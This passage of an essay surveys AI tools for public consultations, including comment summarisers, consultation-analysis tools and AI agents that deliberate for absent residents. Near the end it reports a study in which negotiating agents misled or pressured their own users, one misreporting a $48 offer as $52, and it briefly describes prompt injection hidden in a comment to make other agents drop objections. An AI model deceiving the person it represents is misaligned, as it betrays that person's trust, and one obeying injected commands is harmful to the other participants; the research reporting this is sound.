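*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* recommends a different standard for chatbot answers on political questions, in which each side should approve of the answer equally, regardless of the side's size. This gives the smaller side more than its proportional share. Under this standard, a text about the high street would have to satisfy the 15 disabled residents as much as the 60 people who want the street closed. Group C would be much better off, but so would the 15 people who wanted to exclude them, if those 15 counted as a side.

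A slate also leaves the council with a choice to make, since the street cannot be both open and closed to disabled drivers. Boehmer and colleagues say that their work should at most inform decisions, not automate them. The process also favours statements that capture each person's view as fully as possible, so a slate can miss a compromise that many people would accept but few would choose. In the Polis example, 62 of the 100 residents agreed with closing the street but exempting deliveries and disabled drivers. The council might not learn this from a slate with three statements for full closure, so it would help to ask residents what they could accept as well as what they want.

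A council that makes many decisions can give groups proportional influence over time. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies sequences of decisions in which only one option can win each time, but each group should have influence over the whole sequence in proportion to its size. Over seven decisions, group C could expect to get its way about once. This is reasonable for choosing which park to repair first but poorly suited to the pharmacy decision, because winning a vote about a park would not help the woman collect her medicine.

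## Summarising thousands of comments and what gets left out

Most consultations give officials a report on what people wrote, rather than a group statement or a slate. Few officials read the comments themselves, so if the report omits a view, the people making the decision will probably never see it. The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) notes that at least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments.

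### How a tool turns comments into a report

Organisers used Sensemaker, a set of open-source tools from Google's Jigsaw unit, to summarise the ideas of nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* and the instructions for a later version describe the process in enough detail to show where it can leave out a view.

The later version first uses a language model to pick quotes out of each response, because a single response often makes several points. If the woman in group C writes four sentences about parking charges and one about the pharmacy, the model may extract only quotes about the parking charges.

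Next, the model lists topics and the opinions people expressed on each, then assigns the quotes to them. Quotes that fit nowhere go into a category called "Other", which Jigsaw acknowledges final reports often exclude. The organiser can also hide whole topics in a settings file. The sorting also varies between runs. When Jigsaw repeated the sorting with the first version, comments got the same topics about 90 percent of the time.

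The model then drafts the text in three steps. It summarises the quotes behind each opinion, combines those summaries into one for the topic, and condenses the topic summaries into an overview. After the first step, it works from summaries that have already lost detail. If a point had an 80 percent chance of being kept at each step, it would reach the overview only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

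The first version also had fixed limits. Its overview drew on every subtopic, but its list of key themes covered only the five subtopics with the most statements, and the section on each subtopic named at most five themes. Where residents had voted on one another's statements, the parts on agreement and disagreement ignored any statement with fewer than 20 votes. Jigsaw set this minimum so that two votes in favour would not look like broad support, which is sensible, but it also excludes statements that arrived too late to get 20 votes.

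Finally, the report displays quotes. The later version scores them for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and personal stories, and shows the highest-scoring first. This could favour the woman, who has a story to tell, over a neighbour who just writes "Bad idea".

### What a sample misses

An organiser can save money by giving the model only a sample of the comments. With 30 random comments out of several thousand, the risk of missing a view held by 3 percent of people is about 40 percent (0.97³⁰), the same as with a random panel of 30. Cutting that risk to 5 percent takes 99 comments, or about 600 for a view held by one person in 200. A single mention may not be enough, since a model that looks for common themes can miss it. With 99 comments, there is still a 20 percent chance that the 3 percent view appears only once or not at all.

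Human analysts run the same risk. Civil servants generally read a subset of responses to identify common themes, then sort all the responses into them. Consult, the tool built by Incubator for AI, has the clear advantage of drawing its themes from all the available responses. Lazar and Manuali add that officials' own analysis of large consultations plausibly loses information and is biased, because people cannot reliably process that much text. An AI summary should therefore be compared with the report that an overworked team would have written.

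### Eighteen models and 3,000 opinions

Even a model that receives every comment can leave a lot out of its summary. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how people would change the tipping system. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of larger and smaller sets of these opinions.

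Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, six people to each. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- representativeness, or how far it reflected their perspective
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Raters also compared the summary with a second one. None had contributed to the summaries they rated, so the ratings do not measure whether contributors felt represented.

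Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the researchers checked whether language models could replace the human judges. They gave a range of models the same questions, opinions and summaries that the judges had seen. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's did not exceed 0.4 on any quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then trained a much smaller model on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. Its correlation with people's ratings averaged about 0.48, while the next-best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20.

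The trained judge does better, but its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness is still only about 0.50, which means it accounts for a quarter of the variation in those ratings. It may be good enough to compare averages over thousands of opinions, but it isn't reliable enough to determine whether a summary covers one person's comment.

The researchers used this judge to score summaries by 18 models against each of the opinions being summarised. Overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-5-mini scoring highest. Under the researchers' conversion, one point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125 on this scale, so the best and worst models were about 0.6 of a point apart. All 18 models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the weaknesses they shared.

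Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models don't make use of larger sets, but 100 people may already have made most of the common points. An average score is also a poor measure of how well a summary represents rare views. If a summary's score fell by 0.3 for a group that made up 3 percent of participants, the average would fall by less than 0.01.

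The order of the comments did not seem to matter. In lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, two models represented opinions near the end about as well as those near the beginning. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but this test does not support that claim.

### How much less the summaries covered minorities

Zhu and colleagues defined a minority opinion in two ways, one of which relied on participants' own judgement. For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI had changed people's lives, they collected 1,000 new opinions per question and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Those who answered yes formed the self-reported minority.

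The second definition used only the text. The researchers turned each opinion into a text embedding and sorted the opinions by stance or topic. Within each group, they looked for outliers, opinions with unusually few others close to them in meaning. On tariffs, they found 108 outliers. They later repeated the analysis on all ten questions, with 300 opinions each.

The table shows how much lower the judge scored representativeness for minority opinions than for the rest.

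| Definition of minority | Question | Gap (0 to 1 scale) | Gap in rating points (1 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-reported | AI in daily life | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Outliers | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Outliers | AI in daily life | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Outliers | All ten | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random selection, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 | 0.01 |

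The random selection contained as many opinions as the outlier group, so the group's size does not account for the gap. Across the ten questions, the gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 between models, which suggests that an organiser could not remove it by switching to another of these models.

A gap of 0.3 points is small, but it is an average. The summaries may have covered every minority opinion slightly less well than other opinions, or they may have covered nine in ten just as well and left out the tenth almost entirely. The second case would be much worse for someone like the woman in group C. Part of the gap may also come from the judge, if it gives unusual opinions low scores even when the summary includes them.

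The two definitions identified mostly different people, with less than 10 percent overlap. One person in the self-reported minority was unsure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, as many others did. One outlier thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, but did not consider this a minority view. Asking participants whether they feel outnumbered is therefore a poor way to find the rarest arguments, and a search for those arguments will miss most of the people who feel outnumbered.

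### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 participants to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 by how far each represented their perspective. They also voted on one another's responses, and the researchers used these votes to group participants by opinion, with a method adapted from Polis.

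An answer covers a group's view if the group rates the answer at least 4 on average. A model's OvertonScore is the share of views its answer covers, averaged over the questions. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. The score was still only 0.69 when a view counted as covered if any of the eight models' answers covered it.

These models had not seen any public comments, so the scores show which views a model leaves out when it relies on its training. Spangher and colleagues found something similar when they asked models for feedback on proposed US regulations. Only 18 to 30 percent of the feedback matched anything in the public's comments. The models criticised the proposals in general terms, without the citations and personal experience that people supplied. A summariser that fills gaps from its training would probably mention accessibility and leave out the pharmacy.

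Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant. Across seven models, those that looked more neutral tended to cover fewer views (correlation −0.41). Seven models are too few to confirm the pattern, but it is plausible because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of the disagreement. An organiser who checks a summary only for bias would not notice the missing views.

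Their test of an automated judge looks more encouraging than Zhu and colleagues' result, but it relied on ratings a council would not have. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each person's ratings of other answers to the same question. It then predicted people's ratings with an average error of 0.66 points, and its ranking of the models closely matched the human one. Averaging each person's other ratings produced an error of 0.70, so Gemini added very little.

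### The same comments under different themes

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports a different weakness in newer models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models labelled the stance and main argument of each of 1,260 comments on a US proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-aid benefits.

The four models identified stance well, agreeing with human labels on 93 to 96 percent of a sample of 150 comments. But all four put the argument under the same theme for only 1.4 percent of comments, and for 78 percent they produced three or four different themes. The choice of model made more difference than the wording of the instructions.

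Some of these differences are harmless. A convenience store worker argued that the rule would make perishable food spoil. One model labelled this "small store burden", another "Inventory waste", and the other two "small business impact". None of the labels is wrong, but only "Inventory waste" would make an official think of spoiled food.

Full agreement rose to 30 percent when the researchers gave the models a list of 17 categories written by nutrition experts, but the researchers argue that the list hides disagreement without resolving it. The models' themes matched the human labels for only 41 to 70 percent of comments, even though their accuracy on stance was above 90 percent. A council that checked only stance would see that every model had correctly counted the woman as an opponent of the closure, but not that her reason was missing.

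### Consult in use

Consult proposes themes for each question, civil servants add, edit or remove themes, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more of them. In 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions tried it on a consultation about disability benefits and employment support. In the Incubator for AI's evaluation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted) with recall (R, the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found). The formula is 2PR/(P + R). If Consult assigns theme A and the reviewer thinks A and C both apply, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

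Consult's average score was 0.816, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 73 percent of responses. When two people reviewed the same responses, their score against each other was 0.710, and they agreed completely on 65 percent. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

This comparison favours Consult. Reviewers started from its answers and changed what they thought was wrong, so a reviewer in a hurry would agree with it by default. Two people who edit the same draft separately will also tend to differ more from each other than from the draft. If each independently leaves 73 percent of responses unchanged, only 53 percent will be left unchanged by both. The two figures also come from separate phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. For responses from an organised campaign, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against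 two reviewers in the first phase and 0.86 against one reviewer in the second. A fairer test would have some reviewers assign themes without seeing Consult's.

The evaluation is also mostly about common views. Reviewers' changes moved the average theme by only half a place in the ranking, but this check excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses. If only three of the town's 100 residents had mentioned the pharmacy, their theme would have been excluded. Reviewers marked 4.5 percent of responses "None of the above", meaning the person made a substantive point that no theme covered. Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, but 4.5 percent is roughly 3,200 responses. Reviewers also added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so by their judgement Consult missed points more often than it invented them.

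The results for disabled and non-disabled respondents were nearly identical. "None of the above" applied to 4.41 and 4.39 percent of their responses respectively, and the F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815. This is good evidence that Consult does not handle disabled people's responses worse overall, but it could still miss a need that only a few disabled people have.

An earlier evaluation, by Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), covered a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports an F1 score of 0.76 and a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. Britain's Department for Transport has developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, and Computer Weekly reports that the team looked at demographic bias.

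### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to put a count beside each claim, such as "3 of 100 comments". Sensemaker already gives the number of statements on each topic. Counts stop a vivid quote from looking like a widespread opinion, but they can mislead when many people submit the same text. In 2017, the US telecoms regulator received about 25 million comments on its internet rules, many from mass campaigns that supplied the wording. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments before analysing them. A council could publish both the total number of comments and the number of distinct texts, though these counts would still describe only the people who responded, who may differ from the town as a whole.

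Links from each sentence of a summary to its source comments let readers check the wording. In Sensemaker's sections on agreement and disagreement, readers can open the original statements and see their votes. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, argues that summaries should be traceable in this way and that the people they represent should be able to contest them. These links can reveal invented or distorted claims, but not missing comments. To catch omissions, the organiser also needs links from each comment to the sentence that covers it, and a list of the comments that no sentence covers. Participants would need access too, and People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* points out that many summary features are visible only to administrators.

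A comment's original wording can also matter to the decision, because officials can borrow a phrase only if they see it. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to compare comments with the US rules that followed. When a comment matched a provision the agency had added, the agency had used the commenter's wording 26 percent of the time.

A quota would reserve space for rare views, for example by requiring the report to mention every theme that at least two people raised. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some form of fairness constraint may improve coverage of minority views, but they did not test one. A quota also works only if the earlier steps kept the rare view separate. If the model has already put the pharmacy under "accessibility", the quota can't protect it because it is no longer a separate theme.

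A separate minority report avoids some of this. One or two people could read everything in "Other" or "None of the above", along with the outliers, and write up what the main summary missed. Consult's reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on a response, so the 3,200 that fitted no theme would take about 17 hours at that pace. There is little direct evidence on how well such reports work, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea behind them. It recommends measuring coverage of rare views separately, because an overall score can hide their omission. An organiser could do this by adding ten invented rare comments to a trial run and counting how many reach the report.

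*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* offers a more general check, which breaks people's responses into single claims and measures how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell when the user had revealed a belief. The test used answers to questions rather than summaries, but the result is a reason not to tell a summarising tool which option the council prefers.

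Human review has the best evidence behind it, but reviewing 100,000 responses at 19 seconds each would take over 500 hours. Najera and colleagues propose sending people the comments on which models disagree. With the experts' list of categories, the models disagreed about stance or produced three or more themes for a manageable 266 of the 1,260 comments. In a trial on 40 comments, a human reader labelled each one, looked at the models' labels and then revised 21 of the original human labels. Nine of the revisions introduced a theme that had not appeared in the first round. The trial had only one reader, and the study did not judge whether the revisions were improvements. The method also misses any comment that all the models misread in the same way.

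### When more room for rare views misleads

Giving every view equal space can create false balance in a summary, just as in a slate. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct views on gun control. Suppose an answer covers only the most popular view, held by 61 percent of participants, and another held by 5 percent. It scores 0.33 if all six views count equally, but 0.66 if each is weighted by its support. A summary written to maximise the first score could give all six equal space. The researchers offer the weighted version for cases with many very rare views, where omitting one should matter less than omitting a common one.

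Guaranteeing every rare argument a place in the summary also invites astroturfing. A campaigner could submit fifty different objections to the street closure, each appearing to come from a different resident. Counting the comments behind each argument would not expose this, because rare arguments are expected to have few. A model instructed to find minority views may also produce some that nobody holds, which is a good reason to require a source comment for each one.

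Rarity alone is a poor reason to include a comment in a summary. One of the outliers in Zhu and colleagues' data used AI to help ferment kombucha, which has little relevance to policy. How much a preference should count depends largely on how many people share it, whereas a report of fact can be checked. If one person reports that she cannot get from the car park to the pharmacy, and the council finds that she is right, it matters little that only two others mentioned it. The summary could include the report in one sentence: "Three of 100 comments said that some disabled residents can reach the pharmacy only by car; the council has not yet checked this."

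## AI agents that speak for absent participants

Group statements, slates and summaries all depend on people finding time to vote or write. An agent representative takes part in a person's place. It usually interviews the person first, stores the answers, and later uses them to argue in a discussion or rank options on the person's behalf. The woman in group C could explain once that she can't walk far, and her agent could then answer the council's questions about the high street, the buses and a new clinic without her.

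### Why anyone would want one

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) credits the idea of "augmented democracy" to César Hidalgo, who proposed it in 2018 as a middle way between representative and direct democracy. Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes one party's transport policy and another's tax policy has to give up one of them. Voting on each proposal separately would solve this, and although few people have time to read every proposal, a software agent could read them on a voter's behalf.

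*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons to use agents. They could discuss technical subjects that would take a member of the public a lot of training to follow, and they could work with information that a company or government can't share widely. The drawback of the second use is that a person who can't see the information can't judge whether the agent argued well.

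Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help citizens express their own views and understand one another's, not speak for them. They take seriously the objection that a community needs a way to verify that a message represents its members. They also cite experimental evidence that delegating votes works less well than universal voting or abstention.

### What a faithful agent would have to do

One way to test an agent is to check whether it writes what the person would have written. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, consider this test both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because two differently worded comments can lead to the same result, and too lenient because a small difference early in a discussion can grow as others respond to it. Their target is that the group should reach an equivalent outcome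 with the agent as it would have reached with the person. They measure the shortfall roughly as follows:

D = max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

Here ω is the outcome when the real people take part, and ω′ is the outcome when agents replace some or all of them. Q gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over chance, and L measures how far apart the two averages are. The maximum is over all the decision procedures and values considered, so an agent gets the best score, 0, only if it does as well as the person in every case.

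To test this, the researchers used records of 1,662 Habermas Machine discussions with 2,290 people. They trained language models to write each person's critique of the draft group statement, based on the opinion that person had written earlier. They then replaced one or all of a group's critiques with the models' versions, regenerated the revised statement, and used another model to estimate how much the participants would agree with it. With trained agents, estimated agreement fell little or not at all. But the agents had the easier half of the job, since people still wrote the original opinions, and no person judged the results.

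The experiment also shows a problem with the target. An agent that meets it gives a person as much influence as they would have had in person, but that may be none. When the researchers replaced a single critique, a model that compared the final statements found them about equally close to the original whichever agent had written the replacement. The researchers think this is because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. If it would have ignored the woman's objection anyway, her agent could write almost anything without changing the outcome. The formal definition guards against this by considering many procedures, including ones in which her objection would have affected the outcome, but the experiment used only one.

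Jarrett and colleagues say they train such agents for simulation, such as testing a decision procedure before using it, and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

### How well an agent can know its person

Gudiño-Rosero tested how well models could predict individual choices, using data from 267 volunteers in Brazil who chose between pairs of proposals from the two main presidential candidates' 2022 programmes. The models learned from half of the volunteers and predicted the choices of the other half from characteristics such as age, education and political views. The four best models were right 69 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All six models tested were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for people with a college education than for those without one. These are old models, but the pattern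 is worrying for a system meant to help people whom politics already serves badly.

Detailed personal data, such as an interview, can make agents more accurate than demographics alone, though studies disagree on how much. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. On a social survey, the agents were 83 percent as accurate at reproducing people's answers as the people themselves were two weeks later. Agents given only demographic details were 74 percent as accurate. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found no significant improvement from detailed personal data. Accuracy was 0.748 with that data and 0.746 with demographics alone, compared with 0.629 for random answers.

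A model can also get a good average score by predicting that everyone is fairly typical. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that in many set-ups the models' answers stayed close to what people in general would say, and warned that low average error is not evidence that a model's answers are specific to the individual.

### A public trial

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026 it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Each agent keeps a single text file, called its memory, about its user. At intervals set by the user, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that its memory contains enough information. It writes a short opinion, ranks the candidate group statements and may add one of its own. The platform picks the winning group statement using the Schulze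 method, as the Habermas Machine does.

Anyone can join late, so some statements arrive after an agent has ranked the others. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agent next reviews that ranking. A proposal to exempt disabled drivers would start in the middle of the woman's ranking, even if it was exactly what she had asked for.

Users can also have their agent interview them about a topic before it writes their opinion. *Habermolt* uses text embeddings to measure how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, with 1 as the maximum score. Opinions written from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after a topic interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

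This is probably because the model fills gaps in the memory with its own usual answer. Longer memories didn't help, and opinions from agents that users ran on other software were just as alike (0.747). But only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 written from memory, and people who sit through an interview may already have more distinctive views. More varied opinions also aren't necessarily more accurate. Still, a council using such agents would be sensible to require a short interview on the question. The platform's instructions also allow an agent to say that it has no clear position, which may often be the honest answer.

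### Statements that people recognise and statements that officials can use

The researchers then compared ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement, using ten deliberations. Two language models judged the statements for representativeness and actionability. For representativeness, each judge decided whether an agent's profile and opinion were a better fit for the statement or for a baseline statement, which a model had written in a single step. A score of 0.5 means the statement did no better than the baseline. For actionability, the judges used a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is a bare principle, 2 is a direction without specifics, 4 is a commitment that an official could turn into a regulation, and 5 is drafted policy. The table shows five of the ten methods.

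| Method | Representativeness (GPT / Claude as judge) | Actionability (GPT / Claude as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze count | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry count | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Model writes 15 statements, agents rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Model writes one statement (baseline) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Model writes one statement, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |

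The Bradley–Terry count estimates a strength for each statement from the pairwise comparisons it wins. It gave nearly the same results as the Schulze count, so the counting rule mattered little here.

*Habermolt*'s own method produced the most representative statements, while a single model told to be specific produced the most actionable ones. *Habermolt* explains that a statement close to everyone's views tends to be generic, whereas naming an actor or a deadline loses some supporters. The town's agents would easily accept "The high street should be accessible to all", but some would reject "From May, blue badge holders may drive to the pharmacy before noon", which would be much more useful to the council.

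The two judges' scores differ on how severe this trade-off is. By GPT's scores, representativeness falls from 0.62 to 0.26 with the specific statement. By Claude's, it falls only from 0.93 to 0.87 while actionability nearly doubles, so the trade-off looks worthwhile. Asking the users which statement they preferred would settle the question, but no one did. The researchers suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. This might work, but the agents would need to vote again, since people are most likely to dispute the added details.

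### Corrections that arrive too late

Users can edit everything their agent produces. Each week, a model selects the recent action it rates most likely to misrepresent the user, and the platform emails it to them. Only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may not have checked what their agent produced.

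In the few recorded corrections, users softened claims that were too strong, changing "essential" to "supporting" in one case. They also added considerations the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. Users abandoned three of 12 such exchanges without saving a new version. In one of the three, the agent accepted the user's historical point but kept the conclusion the user was arguing against.

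A correction usually updates the agent's memory as well, which improves what it writes next but does not change what it has already written elsewhere. Suppose the woman's agent had said in ten deliberations that she favours car-free streets. After she corrected the memory, the next opinion would be right, but she would have to find and fix the other ten herself. This takes longer the more deliberations the agent has contributed to, and if the council has already acted on one of the results, the fix comes too late.

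The platform also can't distinguish between a correction and a change of mind. A mistake should be corrected everywhere, but a change of mind need not alter an accurate record of what the person previously thought. The researchers propose asking users which one they mean. They also recommend dividing the memory into separate items and linking each to the contributions it shaped, so that correcting an item could also correct those contributions.

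### Which agents get their way

Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago studied agents that talk to one another. In their system, an agent interviews a person and then joins a discussion with four other agents. After each round, another agent, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy.

Researchers first ran 1,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people about rules for groups of AI agents. All the discussions ended at the earliest point allowed because the agents already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90 percent of policies from their own groups, but also in 69 percent of policies from groups they had no part in. Most of these matches would therefore have occurred without those people being represented.

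To create real conflict, the researchers switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one means less for another. They measured how close the group's final budget came to the one each simulated person had wanted before the discussion:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the percentage the person wanted for each priority and g is the percentage the group gave it. The amount subtracted is called the total variation distance. If someone wants to split a privacy budget 50–30–10–10 and the group chooses 30–30–20–20, the differences add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80, which means a fifth of the money went somewhere the person didn't want it.

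A high similarity score does not prove influence, because someone whose views are common will get a similar budget without saying anything. In a version of the experiment that used only Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was 74.99 for a person's own group and 68.77 for other groups on the same topic, so having an agent in the group raised similarity by about 6 points.

The main experiment included 5,947 discussions, after the researchers dropped 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied the instructions to each agent, the speaking order and the underlying model. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's preferred percentages, and when they spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Whether an agent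 argued with logic or emotion made no significant difference.

The Gemini version, with 6,000 discussions, gives the size of the effects.

| Change | Effect on similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | +0.36 |
| 1 point less cooperative, on a 10-point scale | +0.34 |
| Stating preferred percentages | +2.45 |
| Exaggerating preferred percentages | +2.12 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | +1.75 |
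| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |

These effects are larger than they look because the instructions varied widely. Going from 5 words per message to 100 would add about 3.4 points, and going from fully cooperative to fully uncooperative would add about 3.1. If the effects add up, together they would equal the effect of having an agent in the group at all. Exaggeration helped less than honest numbers in the main experiment, and no more than honest numbers in the Gemini version.

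People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain an advantage over those who don't. The traders' association could give its members a tested set of instructions, while the woman might politely ask her agent to be reasonable. Anthis and colleagues reply that longer or firmer arguments may sometimes be justified, because some people have more detailed and assertive views. They also suggest speaking budgets, which would limit how often each agent can speak but let it choose when.

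An organiser could remove much of the advantage more simply by giving every agent the same model and word limit, rotating the speaking order and asking everyone for their preferred numbers. This would be harder on a platform like Habermolt, where users can bring their own agents. The researchers assigned the instructions at random to simulated people, so it is also unclear how unequal instructions would be in practice.

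Manipulation can also come from outside the instructions. In a prompt injection, someone hides a command in ordinary text, hoping a language model will obey it. A comment about parking could include a command for other agents to drop their objections. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks on systems that draft group statements and found that reasoning made models more resistant. In Anthis and colleagues' later study with real participants, 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

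### Taking part directly or through an agent

For that study, the researchers recruited 746 participants online, with quotas to match the US population, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI policy topic. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed and represented them. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

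Average satisfaction on a 10-point scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also rated procedural justice, including whether they had influence over the outcome and whether the process was free of bias. On this measure, the agent scored higher than the single AI and did not differ significantly from direct participation. The plausible range for the difference between direct participation and the agent was −0.01 to 0.12 of a standard deviation, so people may still find taking part directly slightly fairer.

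The researchers report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. This figure matches the results of a questionnaire participants completed after each process, but on the 10-point scale, agents closed only 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap, or a little over half.

The participant was the only human in the direct discussion, alongside four AI agents playing other people and the Policy Writer. One participant found it difficult to keep up with the bots. Opinions split evenly when people were asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but nobody in the study had tried the human version. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether agents could replace a citizens' assembly.

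People preferred to speak for themselves even though they generally thought their agents had represented them accurately. Their accuracy ratings explained virtually none of the satisfaction gap, so people seem to value something about taking part that even an accurate agent can't provide. One participant wrote, "I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". The agents' instructions limited most messages to 15 words, which left little room for explanation. Participants whose agents were less cooperative were more inclined to prefer being represented. Less cooperative agents also get more of what their participants want, so many people might choose them if they could.

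*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar wish for control among 243 people playing trading games in groups of three. Forty-four percent preferred an AI that advised them and 19 percent preferred one that acted for them, although groups earned significantly more only when one that acted for them was available. Players with an adviser often changed or ignored the good offers it suggested. This costs money in a trading game, but a resident who overrules her agent about the high street may be saying what she wants. As a compromise, the researchers suggest that the agent act but give the person some time to veto the action.

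Staying in contact with the user may also help the agent get better results. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations in which a language model played the user. Agents that could consult the user throughout obtained payouts 13.7 percent higher than agents that had only a written description of the user's preferences. A conversation at the start, with no real input afterwards, produced roughly half of that gain. But in 14.3 percent of the negotiations that included a user, agents misled or pressured that user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. People should therefore be able to read what their agent said to others, not only its report to them.

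### The missing change of mind

Deliberation is supposed to change people's views as well as collect them. If a shopkeeper's agent is told about the pharmacy but the shopkeeper isn't, the agent may compromise while he still opposes the exemption as strongly as before.

Agents are also poor at predicting how the opinions of the people they represent would have changed. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, recreated a 2017 South Korean poll in which citizens deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built agents from the records of 498 survey respondents. Among citizens who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3 percent before the three-day discussion and 59.2 percent after it. But with all six models tested, a majority of agents ended up in favor of halting construction. Agents that could not see one another's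 messages reached similar positions, so much of the shift did not come from hearing one another's arguments.

These agents had only a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party to work from, and interviews might have helped them represent people more accurately. But the study points to a difficulty for any agent that speaks for someone. In other simulated debates, agents changed sides much less often when the researchers restated the agents' starting positions. An agent held to what its person said in the interview can't learn from the discussion, but one allowed to change its position may drift towards the model's usual answer. Anthis and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting an agent say what its person might accept but forbidding it to claim that the person has changed their mind.

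The researchers acknowledge that an absent person loses the chance to reconsider. In their study, participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they took part directly and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. This suggests that most of the change still occurs with an agent, but the figures may overstate the agents' effect. Some people would give a different answer if asked again, and the study had no control group that simply answered twice. The represented participants also followed the discussion and rated it after each round, which truly absent people would not do. On Habermolt, users need not even know that a deliberation is taking place. Its developers note that users may change their minds after reading the winning statement, but say that the platform cannot yet show whether they do.

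Anthis and colleagues conclude that agents should amplify human participation, not replace it. In the town, the shopkeeper's agent could tell him the woman's reason and ask whether he still opposes the exemption, but answering would take some of the time the agent was meant to save him.

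## Showing participants how their input was used

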